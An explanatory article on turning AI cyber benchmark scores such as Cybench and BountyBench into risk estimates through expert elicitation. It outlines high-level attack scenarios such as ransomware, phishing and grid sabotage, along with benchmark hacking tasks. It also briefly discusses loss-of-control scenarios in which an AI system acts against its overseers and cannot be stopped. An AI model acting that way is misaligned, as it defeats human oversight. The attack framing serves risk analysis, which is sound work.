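# Turning AI benchmark scores into risk estimates with expert judgement

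## What a benchmark score measures and what a risk estimate needs

AI risk modelling tries to estimate how likely an AI system is to contribute to some harm, and how bad that harm would be. One branch starts from benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI models. Analysts describe step by step how someone could use a model to do damage. They then ask experts how each step would change if the attacker had a model with a given benchmark result, and combine the answers into a probability or an expected loss. Most of this work dates from 2025 or later, and most of it concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons.

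The benchmark Cybench shows how far a score is from a risk estimate. It consists of 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag contests, where security teams break into vulnerable software to find a hidden string, the flag. The model types commands inside a Linux container and submits an answer, which a program compares with the key. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues report a score of around 48% elsewhere for the same model when each task allows a single attempt, so the score depends partly on how attempts are counted. Their paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the 55% score as one of its starting points for estimating the figure a regulator would ask for, the economic damage to expect each year from attacks that use such a model.

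Nobody can calculate a risk estimate from a benchmark score alone. The estimate also depends on how many criminals would use the model, how often each would try, what defences they would meet, and what a successful break-in would cost the victim. Cybench has no data on any of these. In the first published results, Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks. By May 2026, AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) relayed a reported score of 100% for Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who knew only those two scores could not tell whether losses from cybercrime had doubled in the meantime or stayed flat.

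### The risk equation

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of risk from the international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability that a harm occurs with its severity. It also cites an older formulation by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who described risk in terms of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of tasks, given to every model in the same way, and is none of these. Touzet and colleagues treat it as an input to a risk model and object to the habit of presenting it as the output.

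The scenario comes first. A *risk scenario* is a described sequence of events that leads from an actor with a given capability to a defined harm. In one of the nine scenarios in the cyber report by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, about ten experienced criminals get into a small company through a flaw in its public web application, copy and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom. The analyst then splits the scenario into *risk factors*, quantities that experts can estimate one at a time. For deliberate misuse there are four, and the risk is their product:

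risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

If harm is measured in dollars, the result is in dollars per year; deaths would be a more natural unit for a biological scenario. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) begins with three terms: how often the sequence of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. The paper splits the first term in two because AI could affect each half differently. AI may draw in people who would otherwise not have attacked anyone, and it may let existing attackers work faster.

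An example with invented numbers illustrates the equation. Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. Now suppose an AI model increases the number of gangs by 10%, the attempts per gang by 25%, the success rate from 5% to 7%, and the damage per success by 10%. Together, these fairly modest changes raise the expected loss to about $42 million a year, a little more than double.

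The $20 million is the *baseline*, the estimate if attackers get no useful help from AI. The rise to $42 million is the *uplift*. People also use that word for the change in a single factor, such as the extra two percentage points on the success rate, so it is worth checking which one an author means. Multiplying the factors treats them as unrelated, which they probably aren't, because more gangs will presumably want to try if attacks succeed more often. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the connection out for simplicity.

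So far no test result has entered the calculation. To include one, the analyst needs a *key risk indicator*, a measurement of an AI system that a risk factor can be made to depend on. Candidates include benchmarks; red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model; and *uplift studies*, experiments that compare how people perform a task with and without AI help. Incident reports could also serve if there were more of them. The methodology paper describes red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive options but uses benchmarks. Red-teaming and uplift studies are expensive and their results apply to one model that soon goes out of date, whereas anyone can cheaply rerun a benchmark on the next model.

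Keeping costs down is a sensible reason, but it means that some relevant skills go untested. Cybench, for instance, has no social engineering tasks, although deceiving an employee is a common way to break into a company. Somebody has to use judgement to bridge the *inference gap* between what a test shows and what it implies for real use. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for doing this, in which experts give numerical judgements and say how uncertain they are.

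### Capability thresholds, the usual practice

Developers mostly use a simpler method based on capability thresholds. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of a dangerous capability, the company applies certain safeguards, such as stricter information security, or pauses deployment. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and companies have since published safety frameworks that rely on such thresholds.

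A threshold set on a test score is attractive because a company can run the test and find out whether the model has crossed it, without having to estimate how many ransomware gangs there are.

Critics reply that the company never measures the risk itself. Murray and colleagues argue that such a company cannot know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or justify claiming that they are sufficient. For example, a filter that blocks nine out of ten malicious requests might be ample against amateur fraudsters but close to useless against a group that keeps trying until it gets the one good answer it needs, and the capability score is the same in both cases.

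Testing capabilities one at a time can also miss risks that come from combining them. A model's skill at finding software flaws and its skill at writing persuasive emails might each fall below the level of concern, but an attacker who has both can do things that neither would allow alone. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe that most thresholds are also qualitative. They argue that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon identifies the right concern but can't be enforced consistently without a number.

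Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, cite the safety document OpenAI released with its model o1, which rated o1 a greater risk than its predecessor, GPT-4o. The section on biological risk contained many separate measurements of what the model could do but did not translate any of them into real-world harm.

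The Murray and Touzet papers all come from SaferAI, an organisation that is developing the alternative, and several of its staff also co-wrote the workshop paper, so the agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks. The core of the argument still seems right. Whoever sets a capability threshold has already judged that only models below it are acceptable with lighter safeguards, and that is a judgement about risk. The company hasn't written down the estimate, which makes it hard for an outsider to dispute.

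Lawmakers have begun to ask about harm more directly. California's law SB 53 concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and no benchmark has results in those units. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define these methods and that researchers have no consensus on what they are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds little research on risk measures for frontier AI, and a lack of guidance on how to present an estimate so that people can use it without overlooking its uncertainty.

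### Why ask experts at all

There is barely any data for estimating losses from benchmark scores statistically, which would mean plotting past damage against the scores of the models that attackers had at the time and fitting a curve. Incident records often omit which tools the attackers used or what an AI system contributed. Jackson and colleagues note that the common portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's part in an incident, even where other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage also vary widely between sources. And as criminals make AI part of their routine work, it is getting harder to find attacks for comparison that were clearly carried out without it.

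Even perfect records of cybercrime losses would not help much yet. Cybench went from a benchmark that models mostly failed to one with a reported perfect score in under two years. Annual loss statistics for that period would supply perhaps two points for a curve relating scores to losses, and much else about cybercrime may have changed in the same period.

There is even less historical data on biological weapons attacks. The methodology paper rightly points out that the lack of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper bound on the risk. But the bound doesn't show how the risk changes when a better model comes out.

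Analysts ask experts to help relate benchmark scores to risk. A security specialist who has watched intrusions succeed and fail can give a range for how much a model that solves a given task would help with a given step of an attack. In a Cybench pilot by Murray and colleagues, seven specialists did this for one step, creating malware.

The shortage of data still limits expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues report that people struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier evidence to calibrate on. Elicitation is also slow and expensive, and it needs an experienced facilitator to keep mental biases in check. An elicited number is probably best read as a summary of thin evidence and professional experience, in a form that other people can inspect. The cyber report says its own figures let experts pinpoint where they disagree, but it advises against using the exact numbers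 for decisions at this stage.

### The precedent in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers had a comparable problem. They had no long record of reactor meltdowns from which to calculate a frequency, so the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, estimated it from the probabilities of the events that make up an accident, using fault trees and event trees. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back through the combinations of component failures and human errors that could produce it. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and works forward through the success or failure of each safety system. Once every branch has a probability, the analyst can calculate the probability of the whole accident.

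Some of those probabilities come from experts. The Commission uses expert elicitation when it estimates the risks of nuclear power plants, and the SaferAI papers repeatedly cite this as a precedent. The 1975 study was criticized, and the Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979, but its method is now a standard part of nuclear regulation.

It is less clear how far the parallel carries over to AI. Engineers can list a reactor's components and the ways in which each can fail. Jackson and colleagues stress that this is not true of general-purpose AI systems, which people use in open-ended settings for purposes that nobody listed in advance. AI risks can also involve attackers who deliberately look for the weakest point in a system, while a component such as a coolant pump fails without intent. The nuclear case is a good argument for breaking a rare disaster into parts and asking experts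 about the parts that lack data, but it gives no reason to expect the first AI risk models to be as accurate as nuclear ones.

In practice the work runs in this order:

1. Scenario: decide who attacks whom, by what steps and with what harm, and split this into risk factors.
2. Baseline: estimate each factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI.
3. Indicator: choose a benchmark and divide its scores into capability levels, each usually marked by the hardest task a model solves reliably.
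4. Elicitation: ask experts what value each factor would take at each level.
5. Combination: turn the separate answers into a distribution for the total risk.
6. Check: compare the estimates with incidents, experiments and other evidence.
7. Use: bring the result into decisions about safeguards, release or regulation.

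## Writing the harm scenario and estimating it without AI

Analysts can't model every crime that AI might assist, so they have to choose which ones to model. In the most detailed example of how to do this, SaferAI's cyber work of December 2025, Murray and colleagues first chose a unit of harm. They counted only economic damage in US dollars, to keep the scenarios comparable, although cyberattacks can also damage reputations, cause distress or, when they hit critical infrastructure, kill people.

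### From 560 combinations to nine

The team described each possible attack by its actor, target and method. They did not treat the victim's defences or the attacker's motive as separate dimensions, because the target largely determines the defences, and the actor and method reveal the motive.

The team described actors with a scale from the think tank RAND, which runs from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for "operational capacity"). OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend. OC3 is comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They took the targets from American and British government lists of critical sectors. For methods, they started with a list by Rodriguez and colleagues, who had studied incidents in which attackers tried to use AI. Entries such as "phishing" cover only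 one step of an attack, so the team worked out fuller sequences with security specialists.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at 560 and narrowed them to nine scenarios. They favoured attacks that have happened often, such as ransomware against companies. They dropped unrealistic pairings, such as a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure, along with near-duplicates and attacks in which they expected AI to make no real difference.

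| No. | Actor | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing and invoice fraud |
| 2 | OC2 | Small organisations with sensitive data | Bought passwords, data theft, extortion |
| 3 | OC2 | Small and medium firms | Phishing, theft and sale of passwords |
| 4 | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Flooding a service until it fails |
| 5 | OC3 | Small or medium company | Ransomware through a public web application |
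| 6 | OC3 | Large company | Ransomware through a public web application |
| 7 | OC4 | Regional electricity utility | Sabotage of control systems |
| 8 | OC4 | Large electricity utility | Sabotage of control systems |
| 9 | OC5 | Defence and aerospace contractor | Espionage with self-altering malware |

Scenarios 5 and 6 are paired, as are 7 and 8, to explore whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

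The full descriptions are much narrower than the table suggests. The company in scenario 5 has 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and its attackers hope for a ransom of about $100,000. Experts need this detail because nobody could sensibly estimate a success rate for "ransomware" in general. But each added detail shrinks the share of cybercrime that the scenario covers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that covering much more of cybercrime would take many more risk models. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk, because they leave out so many scenarios. A lower bound can still help someone choose between two defences, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe.

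The selection rules also bias the sample. Because the team removed attacks in which AI would do little, a finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine scenarios can't show how common such increases are across cybercrime. The team also preferred attacks with a history, so new kinds were less likely to be chosen. Experts had mentioned some, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-driven computer worm. The team thought such cases would probably make up a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That seems reasonable for one year, but less so the longer the nine scenarios stay in use.

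### Splitting an attack into steps

The analyst now has to break the attack into steps whose success an expert can estimate. Murray and colleagues decided against using an attack tree, a diagram of the routes through a particular victim's network, because one network can't represent a whole class of victims. Data at that level of detail are also sparse, and the experts might face too many questions to answer.

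They used MITRE ATT&CK instead, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. At the time, it grouped behaviour under 14 *tactics*, the intermediate goals of an attack. Reconnaissance and Resource Development come before the break-in, which consists of Initial Access and Execution. Once inside, attackers may use Persistence, Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Discovery and Lateral Movement to keep and extend their foothold. Command and Control keeps them in contact with the machines they have taken over, and Collection, Exfiltration and Impact cover the theft or damage.

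An attack need not include all 14 tactics, and attackers can repeat or reorder them. The team kept a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail, which sometimes took thought to decide. For example, an attacker whose Reconnaissance fails completely never launches the attack, which reduces the number of attempts, while mediocre Reconnaissance makes later steps less likely to succeed. In some models, the team therefore set the probability of success at Reconnaissance to 100% and accounted for these effects in other risk factors.

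Each remaining tactic either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if all of them do. Experts give a single probability for each tactic, assuming the previous step worked, even if the attacker has to use the tactic several times. This is quite a simplification, because getting in counts as a full success even if the intruder leaves identifying traces that may make the later steps harder.

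It can also be hard to decide where a scenario should end. The criminals in scenario 3 finish when they put stolen passwords up for sale, but most of the damage comes later, when a buyer uses them. The team modelled the theft in detail and added a much rougher estimate for what the buyers do. They suggest that future work could chain several models together.

### AND, OR and exclusive choice

When a step has several parts or possible methods, the analyst has to decide whether they form an AND or an OR relation. In an AND relation, the attacker needs all of them, such as both getting into a system and running malicious code there. In an OR relation, any one is enough, and the attacker can try each in turn. For example, an attacker who fails to deceive an employee can still look for a flaw in a public-facing server.

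SaferAI adds a relation called CHOICE, in which any one method is enough but the attacker can try only one. Murray and colleagues give the example of a data thief who can send files out through a hidden network channel or have an insider carry them out on a USB stick. Once the thief has started on one route, switching to the other risks exposure.

This decision can matter as much as the probabilities. If two independent methods each work 30% of the time, the attacker succeeds 9% of the time when both are necessary (AND), 30% when only one attempt is possible (CHOICE), and 51% when there is time to try both (OR). A failed first attempt may alert the victim, which turns an OR into a CHOICE. Whether that happens depends mostly on the victim's defences, so a benchmark score isn't enough to determine it.

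The calculation also treats any route the analyst has not included as impossible. Modellers normally allow for such routes with a *leak* term, a small probability that the attacker succeeds by one of them. Murray and colleagues omitted this term for simplicity, which tends to lower the estimated success rate.

### When to stop splitting

Each ATT&CK tactic covers many specific techniques, and an analyst could ask experts about each one. Narrow questions are easier to answer because the expert has less to consider at once. The answers also show which step is holding attackers back, and they are easier to match to benchmarks, which usually test narrow skills.

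However, narrow questions leave out some of what an expert knows. A specialist asked whether a state's hackers will get into a certain kind of network can draw on everything she has seen, including methods she would not think to list. If the analyst instead asks only about three named methods, the estimate won't reflect the rest of her experience.

Experts may also imagine different mechanisms. Suppose one expert pictures a fast, noisy attack that gets in 80% of the time and then avoids detection 20% of the time. Another pictures a slow, careful attack that gets in 20% of the time and then avoids detection 80% of the time. Both expect 16% of attacks to succeed. Averaging their answers step by step gives 50% for each step and 25% overall, which describes an attack neither expert imagined. SaferAI avoids this error by keeping each expert's answers together in the calculation, but one expert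 can still imagine different attacks from one question to the next.

Murray and colleagues generally split a step until an expert can plausibly estimate each piece. They leave a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it is done. In the cyber work, they also stopped splitting where success was already very likely, or where the attackers' methods were too varied or too little known, as with state hackers. An analyst can also skip the splitting entirely and ask for one overall probability.

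Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that much detail is worth adding while the data are so poor, and worried that it gives a false sense of accuracy. Each added quantity can also depend on all the others, so going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs from ten to 45. Most current risk models treat the quantities in these pairs as unrelated, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Given how weak some of the inputs are, the sceptics seem to be right, at least about steps on which the experts have little direct experience.

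### Setting the baseline

In Murray and colleagues' baseline, attackers may have access to AI, but only AI that could not solve even the easiest of the benchmark tasks that the experts later use to judge uplift. The team took its figures from security companies, consultancies, the specialist press, government agencies and police. Where there were no aggregate statistics, the team generalised from individual cases. A specialist reviewed each model, and the team usually accepted the suggested changes.

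Most of the statistics covered roughly the previous two to three years, which the team regards as a period before criminals widely used AI. As support, they mention that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. Those five of the 40 tasks were presumably among the easier ones, but solving them already exceeds what the team's own definition of the baseline allows, so some of the baseline data may come from attackers who had a little help from AI.

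For example, the team estimated an attacker's chance of success at one step of a ransomware attack on a small company. The step was Execution, in which the attacker's code runs on the victim's machines. The team had some evidence that about half of companies, not necessarily small ones, used advanced detection software. They reasoned that small firms often lack the staff to act on an alert in time. They estimated a 50% chance of success, with a range from 20% to 90%, and warned that the source material was weak.

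### Three false numbers

With sources like these, much depends on the reviewer. In a small SaferAI test of whether a reviewer would notice a bad value, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and rewriting the reasoning to match. They raised the probability of Execution from 50% to 85% and that of Privilege Escalation, in which the intruder gains greater control over the system, from 70% to 90%. They lowered the probability of Collection, the gathering of files worth stealing, from 90% to 25%.

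The expert objected to all three. He called the Execution figures "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. He also thought the Privilege Escalation figures were a little high, but did not offer his own, and he did not expect Collection to slow attackers much. The team concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyber.

One reviewer's result is weak evidence for that conclusion. A person who notices only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight. The team had also warned this expert that the scenario might contain false values, so he was looking for them. The paper does not report how many genuine values he disputed. If he had criticised nine of the twelve values at random, he would have had a 38% chance of including all three false ones.

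The test also treated the team's original estimates as correct, although the team had marked all three as weakly sourced. At most, the test suggests that an alert specialist can spot large errors in a familiar kind of attack. Murray and colleagues recognise that a reviewer who has had no warning may give estimates close to the numbers already on the page. They suggest having several experts build models themselves and then reconcile the results, which would cost more.

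### What the records leave out

Estimating how often a step succeeds requires counting failures as well as successes, and a reviewer can't supply those counts if nobody collected them. Criminals publish little, and they mostly reveal attacks that worked. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputation, and they can report only the attacks they detect. With 40 known break-ins, the success rate would be 10% if there were 400 attempts and 1% if there were 4,000.

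The sources conflict partly because each relies on unstated assumptions. One likely cause of confusion is the unit. A phishing campaign can consist of thousands of emails, so the success rate per campaign can be very different from the success rate per email.

Cybercrime figures more than a year old may be out of date, but newer ones increasingly include criminals who use AI. Jackson and colleagues think that uplift studies with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to get a comparison without AI. Such studies won't work for every scenario, because nobody can run a realistic trial of a leading state's hackers spying on a defence contractor.

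Criminals and defenders keep adapting to each other. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data, but now increasingly only steals it. Ransom payments can vary greatly from year to year. Murray and colleagues left out improvements in defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders.

As a result, the baseline describes the recent past, but a strict comparison would need an estimate for the coming year without AI. If ransom payments were going to fall anyway because more firms keep good backups, a baseline built on old payments is too high. The estimated uplift in dollars will then probably be too high as well, because the model multiplies damage by the other factors.

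An analyst could build the defenders' reactions into the model, or simulate many attackers and defenders responding to one another, but either approach adds quantities to estimate. The analyst could instead keep the model simple and revise it often, though workshop participants worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

### Scenarios with no baseline

Some attacks have never happened, so their baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools, attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. An expert can't say that AI would double the number of such attackers when there are none, and so has to estimate an absolute number without a past rate to start from.

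Loss-of-control scenarios are harder to compare with a baseline. In these scenarios, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. A gang can carry out a ransomware attack without AI, but loss of control requires an AI system by definition. The risk without AI is therefore zero, so all of the risk counts as uplift and cannot be expressed as a multiple of the baseline.

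The analyst also has less to go on when writing the scenario. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no equivalent of ATT&CK and no historical analogues, so it is hard to judge whether a set of scenarios is close to complete. Traditional hazard analysis works best when an accident starts with a broken component. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that it is often inadequate for AI systems, which can learn, change and create risk while every component behaves as intended. The paper favours System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe interactions between a system and whatever is supposed to control it. STPA may help an analyst describe how control could fail, but it doesn't provide a starting probability.

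An analyst could get around the problem by comparing a new AI model with its predecessor, or with the same model under tighter restrictions. The older or more restricted version would be a reference point for estimating how much risk the other adds, but its own risk would still need a separate estimate.

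## Choosing a benchmark and dividing its scores into capability levels

Once there is a baseline, the analyst has to choose a key risk indicator. SaferAI uses benchmarks, and Murray and colleagues' methodology paper gives three main criteria for choosing one. The benchmark should be unsaturated, meaning the best models still score well below the maximum. Researchers should accept it as a meaningful measure, which the team judges by citations and its place on well-known leaderboards. Its tasks should also resemble what the attacker has to do in the scenario, and specialists check this.

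Three further criteria mainly keep the work simple. First, the scoring must be fixed. The team therefore excludes benchmarks that use another AI model to grade answers, because an update to the grader would change the results. Second, the tasks should be realistic and substantial, since hundreds of multiple-choice questions are hard to connect to one step of an attack. Third, the analyst must be able to rank the tasks by difficulty.

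Some of these criteria conflict. A benchmark needs time to collect citations, and models get better at it in the meantime, so the best models often already score close to the maximum on a well-accepted benchmark.

### From 24 benchmarks to two

Murray and colleagues considered 24 benchmarks for the cyber report and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. They rejected the others, often because the benchmark consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model as grader.

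Cybench's tasks are security puzzles. In one, MOTP, the model receives the source code of a login page. The files reveal the username and password, and a mistake in how the code compares values lets an attacker skip the one-time password. Other tasks involve cryptography, forensics or taking apart compiled programs. Stanford CRFM notes that such puzzles typically demonstrate a single skill, while real attacks can chain several flaws.

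In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used real software instead. They rebuilt 25 open-source systems with 40 known flaws, for which outside researchers had earned rewards of $10 to $30,485. For example, a missing check in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let one customer delete another's project. Each flaw comes with three tasks. In Detect, the model must find a flaw without hints and write a working attack. In Exploit, it gets a description of the flaw and must attack it. In Patch, it must repair the flaw.

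SaferAI uses only the Detect results, because Detect is the hardest task and the most relevant to its scenarios. A program runs the model's attack on the flawed software and on repaired versions. The model succeeds if a repair stops the attack, or if the attack does certain obvious damage, such as crashing the server. A model that finds a flaw nobody knew about may get no credit, because none of the prepared repairs would stop its attack.

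The team generally used Cybench for risk factors that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting flaws in working systems. Neither benchmark tests steps such as phishing, but the team still used one of the two for them, assuming that a model that solves harder security tasks is probably more capable in other ways too.

This seems a poor assumption for phishing, because a model could write convincing fake invoices long before it could solve any of the security puzzles. Under SaferAI's definition, such a model would still belong to the baseline, so the help it gives fraudsters would not count as uplift.

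### Ranking the tasks

Cybench has a ready-made measure of difficulty, First Solve Time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve a task in the original contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and they predicted the results of the 2024 models well. In Stanford CRFM's main test, models solved, at least once, 73% of the tasks with a First Solve Time of up to 11 minutes, and none of the tasks with a longer one.

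The measure is still noisy. A task can take people a long time because it is tedious, which may not make it harder for a model. The fastest team may have had a specialist in the task's subject. Times from different contests are also hard to compare because the teams were different.

BountyBench has no equivalent. The size of the reward is an unreliable guide, perhaps because companies pay for how serious a flaw is and not for how hard it was to find. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model rank the tasks in four ways. It gave each task a difficulty score, estimated how long a person would need, repeatedly picked the easiest remaining task, and repeatedly picked the hardest. (The methodology paper leaves out the time estimate and lists only three.) The team merged the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that adds up each candidate's positions. With three tasks and invented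 rankings, where 1 is the easiest, it works like this:

| Ranking | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Estimated human time | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Easiest first | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hardest first | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The merged order is A, B, C. The count evens out occasional disagreements, but if the language model always makes the same mistake about a certain kind of task, all four rankings will contain it.

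The team also had specialists rank some of the tasks, and Murray and colleagues report a high correlation between these rankings and the automatic order. This is somewhat reassuring, but it shows only that people and a language model agree on which tasks look hard. The methodology paper defines difficulty by how often a representative sample of models succeeds, which neither the specialists nor the language model measured.

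### From a ranking to five levels

The team next picks tasks at regular intervals along the ranked list. If a task is too similar to others in the selection, they can replace it with a neighbour on the list that requires a different skill. They aim for about five tasks per benchmark, because experts have to give new estimates for each one. The human experts in the cyber study worked with these:

| Level | Cybench task (rank out of 42) | BountyBench task (rank out of 47) |
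|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgent (3) | AgentScope (3) |
| 2 | Primary Knowledge (11) | LibreChat (16) |
| 3 | Partial Tenacity (24) | MLflow (31) |
| 4 | Shuffled AES (34) | Gunicorn (42) |
| 5 | Randsubware (38) | PyTorch Lightning (47) |

The Cybench list has 42 entries because the online version includes two tasks that are not in the paper. SaferAI's BountyBench list has 47, although Zhang and colleagues count 40 flaws. The team used ten tasks per benchmark for the language models that stood in for experts.

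A model reaches a level if it solves that level's task more than 90% of the time, solves the easier tasks as well, and mostly fails at harder ones. Checking this takes many attempts. One attempt per task, as in the main Cybench test of 2024, isn't enough to tell a reliable model from a lucky one. Even ten successes in ten attempts aren't conclusive, because a model with a true success rate of 80% would manage that about one time in nine.

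### Placing 55% and 12.5% on the scale

Developers often publish only an overall percentage, so Murray and colleagues had to work out which capability level it corresponds to. In an appendix to the cyber report, they explain how they did this for the best results they knew of in late 2025.

On Cybench, that was the 55% scored by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had run only 37 of the 42 tasks, so the model had solved about 20. The team assumed that it would have failed the other five, which lowers its score to 48%. The two figures reported for this model therefore seem to differ because of the number of tasks counted, not the number of attempts. The team then assumed that the 20 solved tasks were the 20 easiest. The twentieth has a First Solve Time of 45 minutes. Of the tasks the human experts had considered, the hardest one below that was Primary Knowledge, at 11 minutes. On the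 finer scale for language models, it was Labyrinth Linguist, at 43 minutes.

The team tried two other calculations, using solve rates that Anthropic had also reported. Sonnet 4.5 solved around 99% of the tasks with a time under 21 minutes, 50% of those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of those above 90 minutes. Counting only the first group gives Primary Knowledge on both scales. Adding half of the middle group gives the same result as the original calculation.

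Murray and colleagues call these results almost perfectly consistent, but much of the agreement comes from the coarse scale. A model that reaches any rank from 11 to 23 is placed at Primary Knowledge, so scores of 26% and 55% would produce the same risk estimate. Labyrinth Linguist is in the middle group, where Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only about half the time, so the model may well not have met the nine-in-ten rule for that level.

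The BountyBench calculation is stranger. The best result was 12.5% on Detect, from OpenAI's o3 model using the company's coding agent, Codex CLI. It solved five tasks, which SaferAI's list ranks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The team added these ranks to get 113. They then looked for the longest run of consecutive tasks, starting at rank 1, whose ranks add up to no more than 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would bring the sum to 120, so they placed the model at task 14.

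This gives a lot of credit for a few hard tasks. The experts had to imagine a model that reliably solves all of the first 14 tasks, but the real model had solved two of them, with up to three attempts at each. If the team had counted solved tasks, as they did for Cybench, the model would have been at task 5.

The human experts' version also seems to contain a slip. The appendix places the model at LibreChat and lists that task as rank 13, but the table of selected tasks lists it as rank 16. If the table is right, the team's own rule would place the model one level lower, at AgentScope. Murray and colleagues describe the procedure as imperfect, noting that allowing three attempts makes the model look better, while the lack of BountyBench results for newer models probably makes the state of the art look worse.

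### Hard tasks solved, easy tasks failed

The scale depends on the *monotonicity assumption* that a model which solves a hard task can also solve every easier one. On average, the Cybench results fit this assumption fairly well, but the BountyBench result doesn't. The five tasks that o3 solved have an average rank of 22.6, and five tasks drawn at random would average 24. This result doesn't support the ranking, though five tasks are too few to show that the ranking is useless.

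One reason to expect exceptions is that some tasks need specialist knowledge. The slowest Cybench task, Robust CBC, requires several insights about cryptography, and in 2024 no model solved it even with hints. A later model that is very good at mathematics might solve it but fail a web puzzle that most contestants find easy.

Training choices can also leave a model much better at one skill than at a related one. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finds software flaws at close to the rate of the company's stronger Mythos 5 but is well behind at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic attributes this gap to a decision not to train Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks. A human specialist who excels at finding flaws can usually exploit some of them, so an expert who hears only how well a model finds flaws may overestimate how well it can exploit them.

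An analyst could use a separate scale for each skill. This would match the steps of an attack better, but each scale would have fewer tasks and the experts would have to answer more questions. Another improvement would be to rank tasks by how models perform on them. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define a task's difficulty by its median solve rate across the models they tested. This requires results for every task, which developers often don't publish, but it avoids guessing which tasks will be hard for models.

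### What else changes a score

The same AI model can get very different scores depending on the software around it and the number of attempts it gets. On BountyBench's Detect tasks, o3 scored 12.5% with Codex CLI and 0% with a simpler agent that Zhang and colleagues had built. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks with one attempt and 17.5% with three. Fuller control of a terminal reduced GPT-4o's three-attempt score to 10% but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 17.5% to 20%.

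A model's score also depends on how much computing time it gets. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, analysed ten models' results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. All ten models were still improving at that limit, so a low score from a short test may reflect the early cutoff. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually perform better than older ones at large token budgets, so a small fixed budget can hide progress between generations.

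It would make sense for a risk model to match the budget to the attacker, since an amateur with $1,000 can't run a model for as long as an intelligence agency can. SaferAI's mapping applies a single state-of-the-art level for each benchmark to both amateurs and state hackers, so it probably overestimates the amateurs, underestimates the state hackers, or both.

Leaked test data can raise a score without any gain in skill. When Cybench came out, nearly half of its tasks were newer than the training data of most models tested. The tasks' dates no longer protect against leaks, because the contests they come from date from 2022 to 2024 and the organisers published detailed solutions. Stanford CRFM reports that on another benchmark, which uses tasks from a student contest, Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its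 training data ended.

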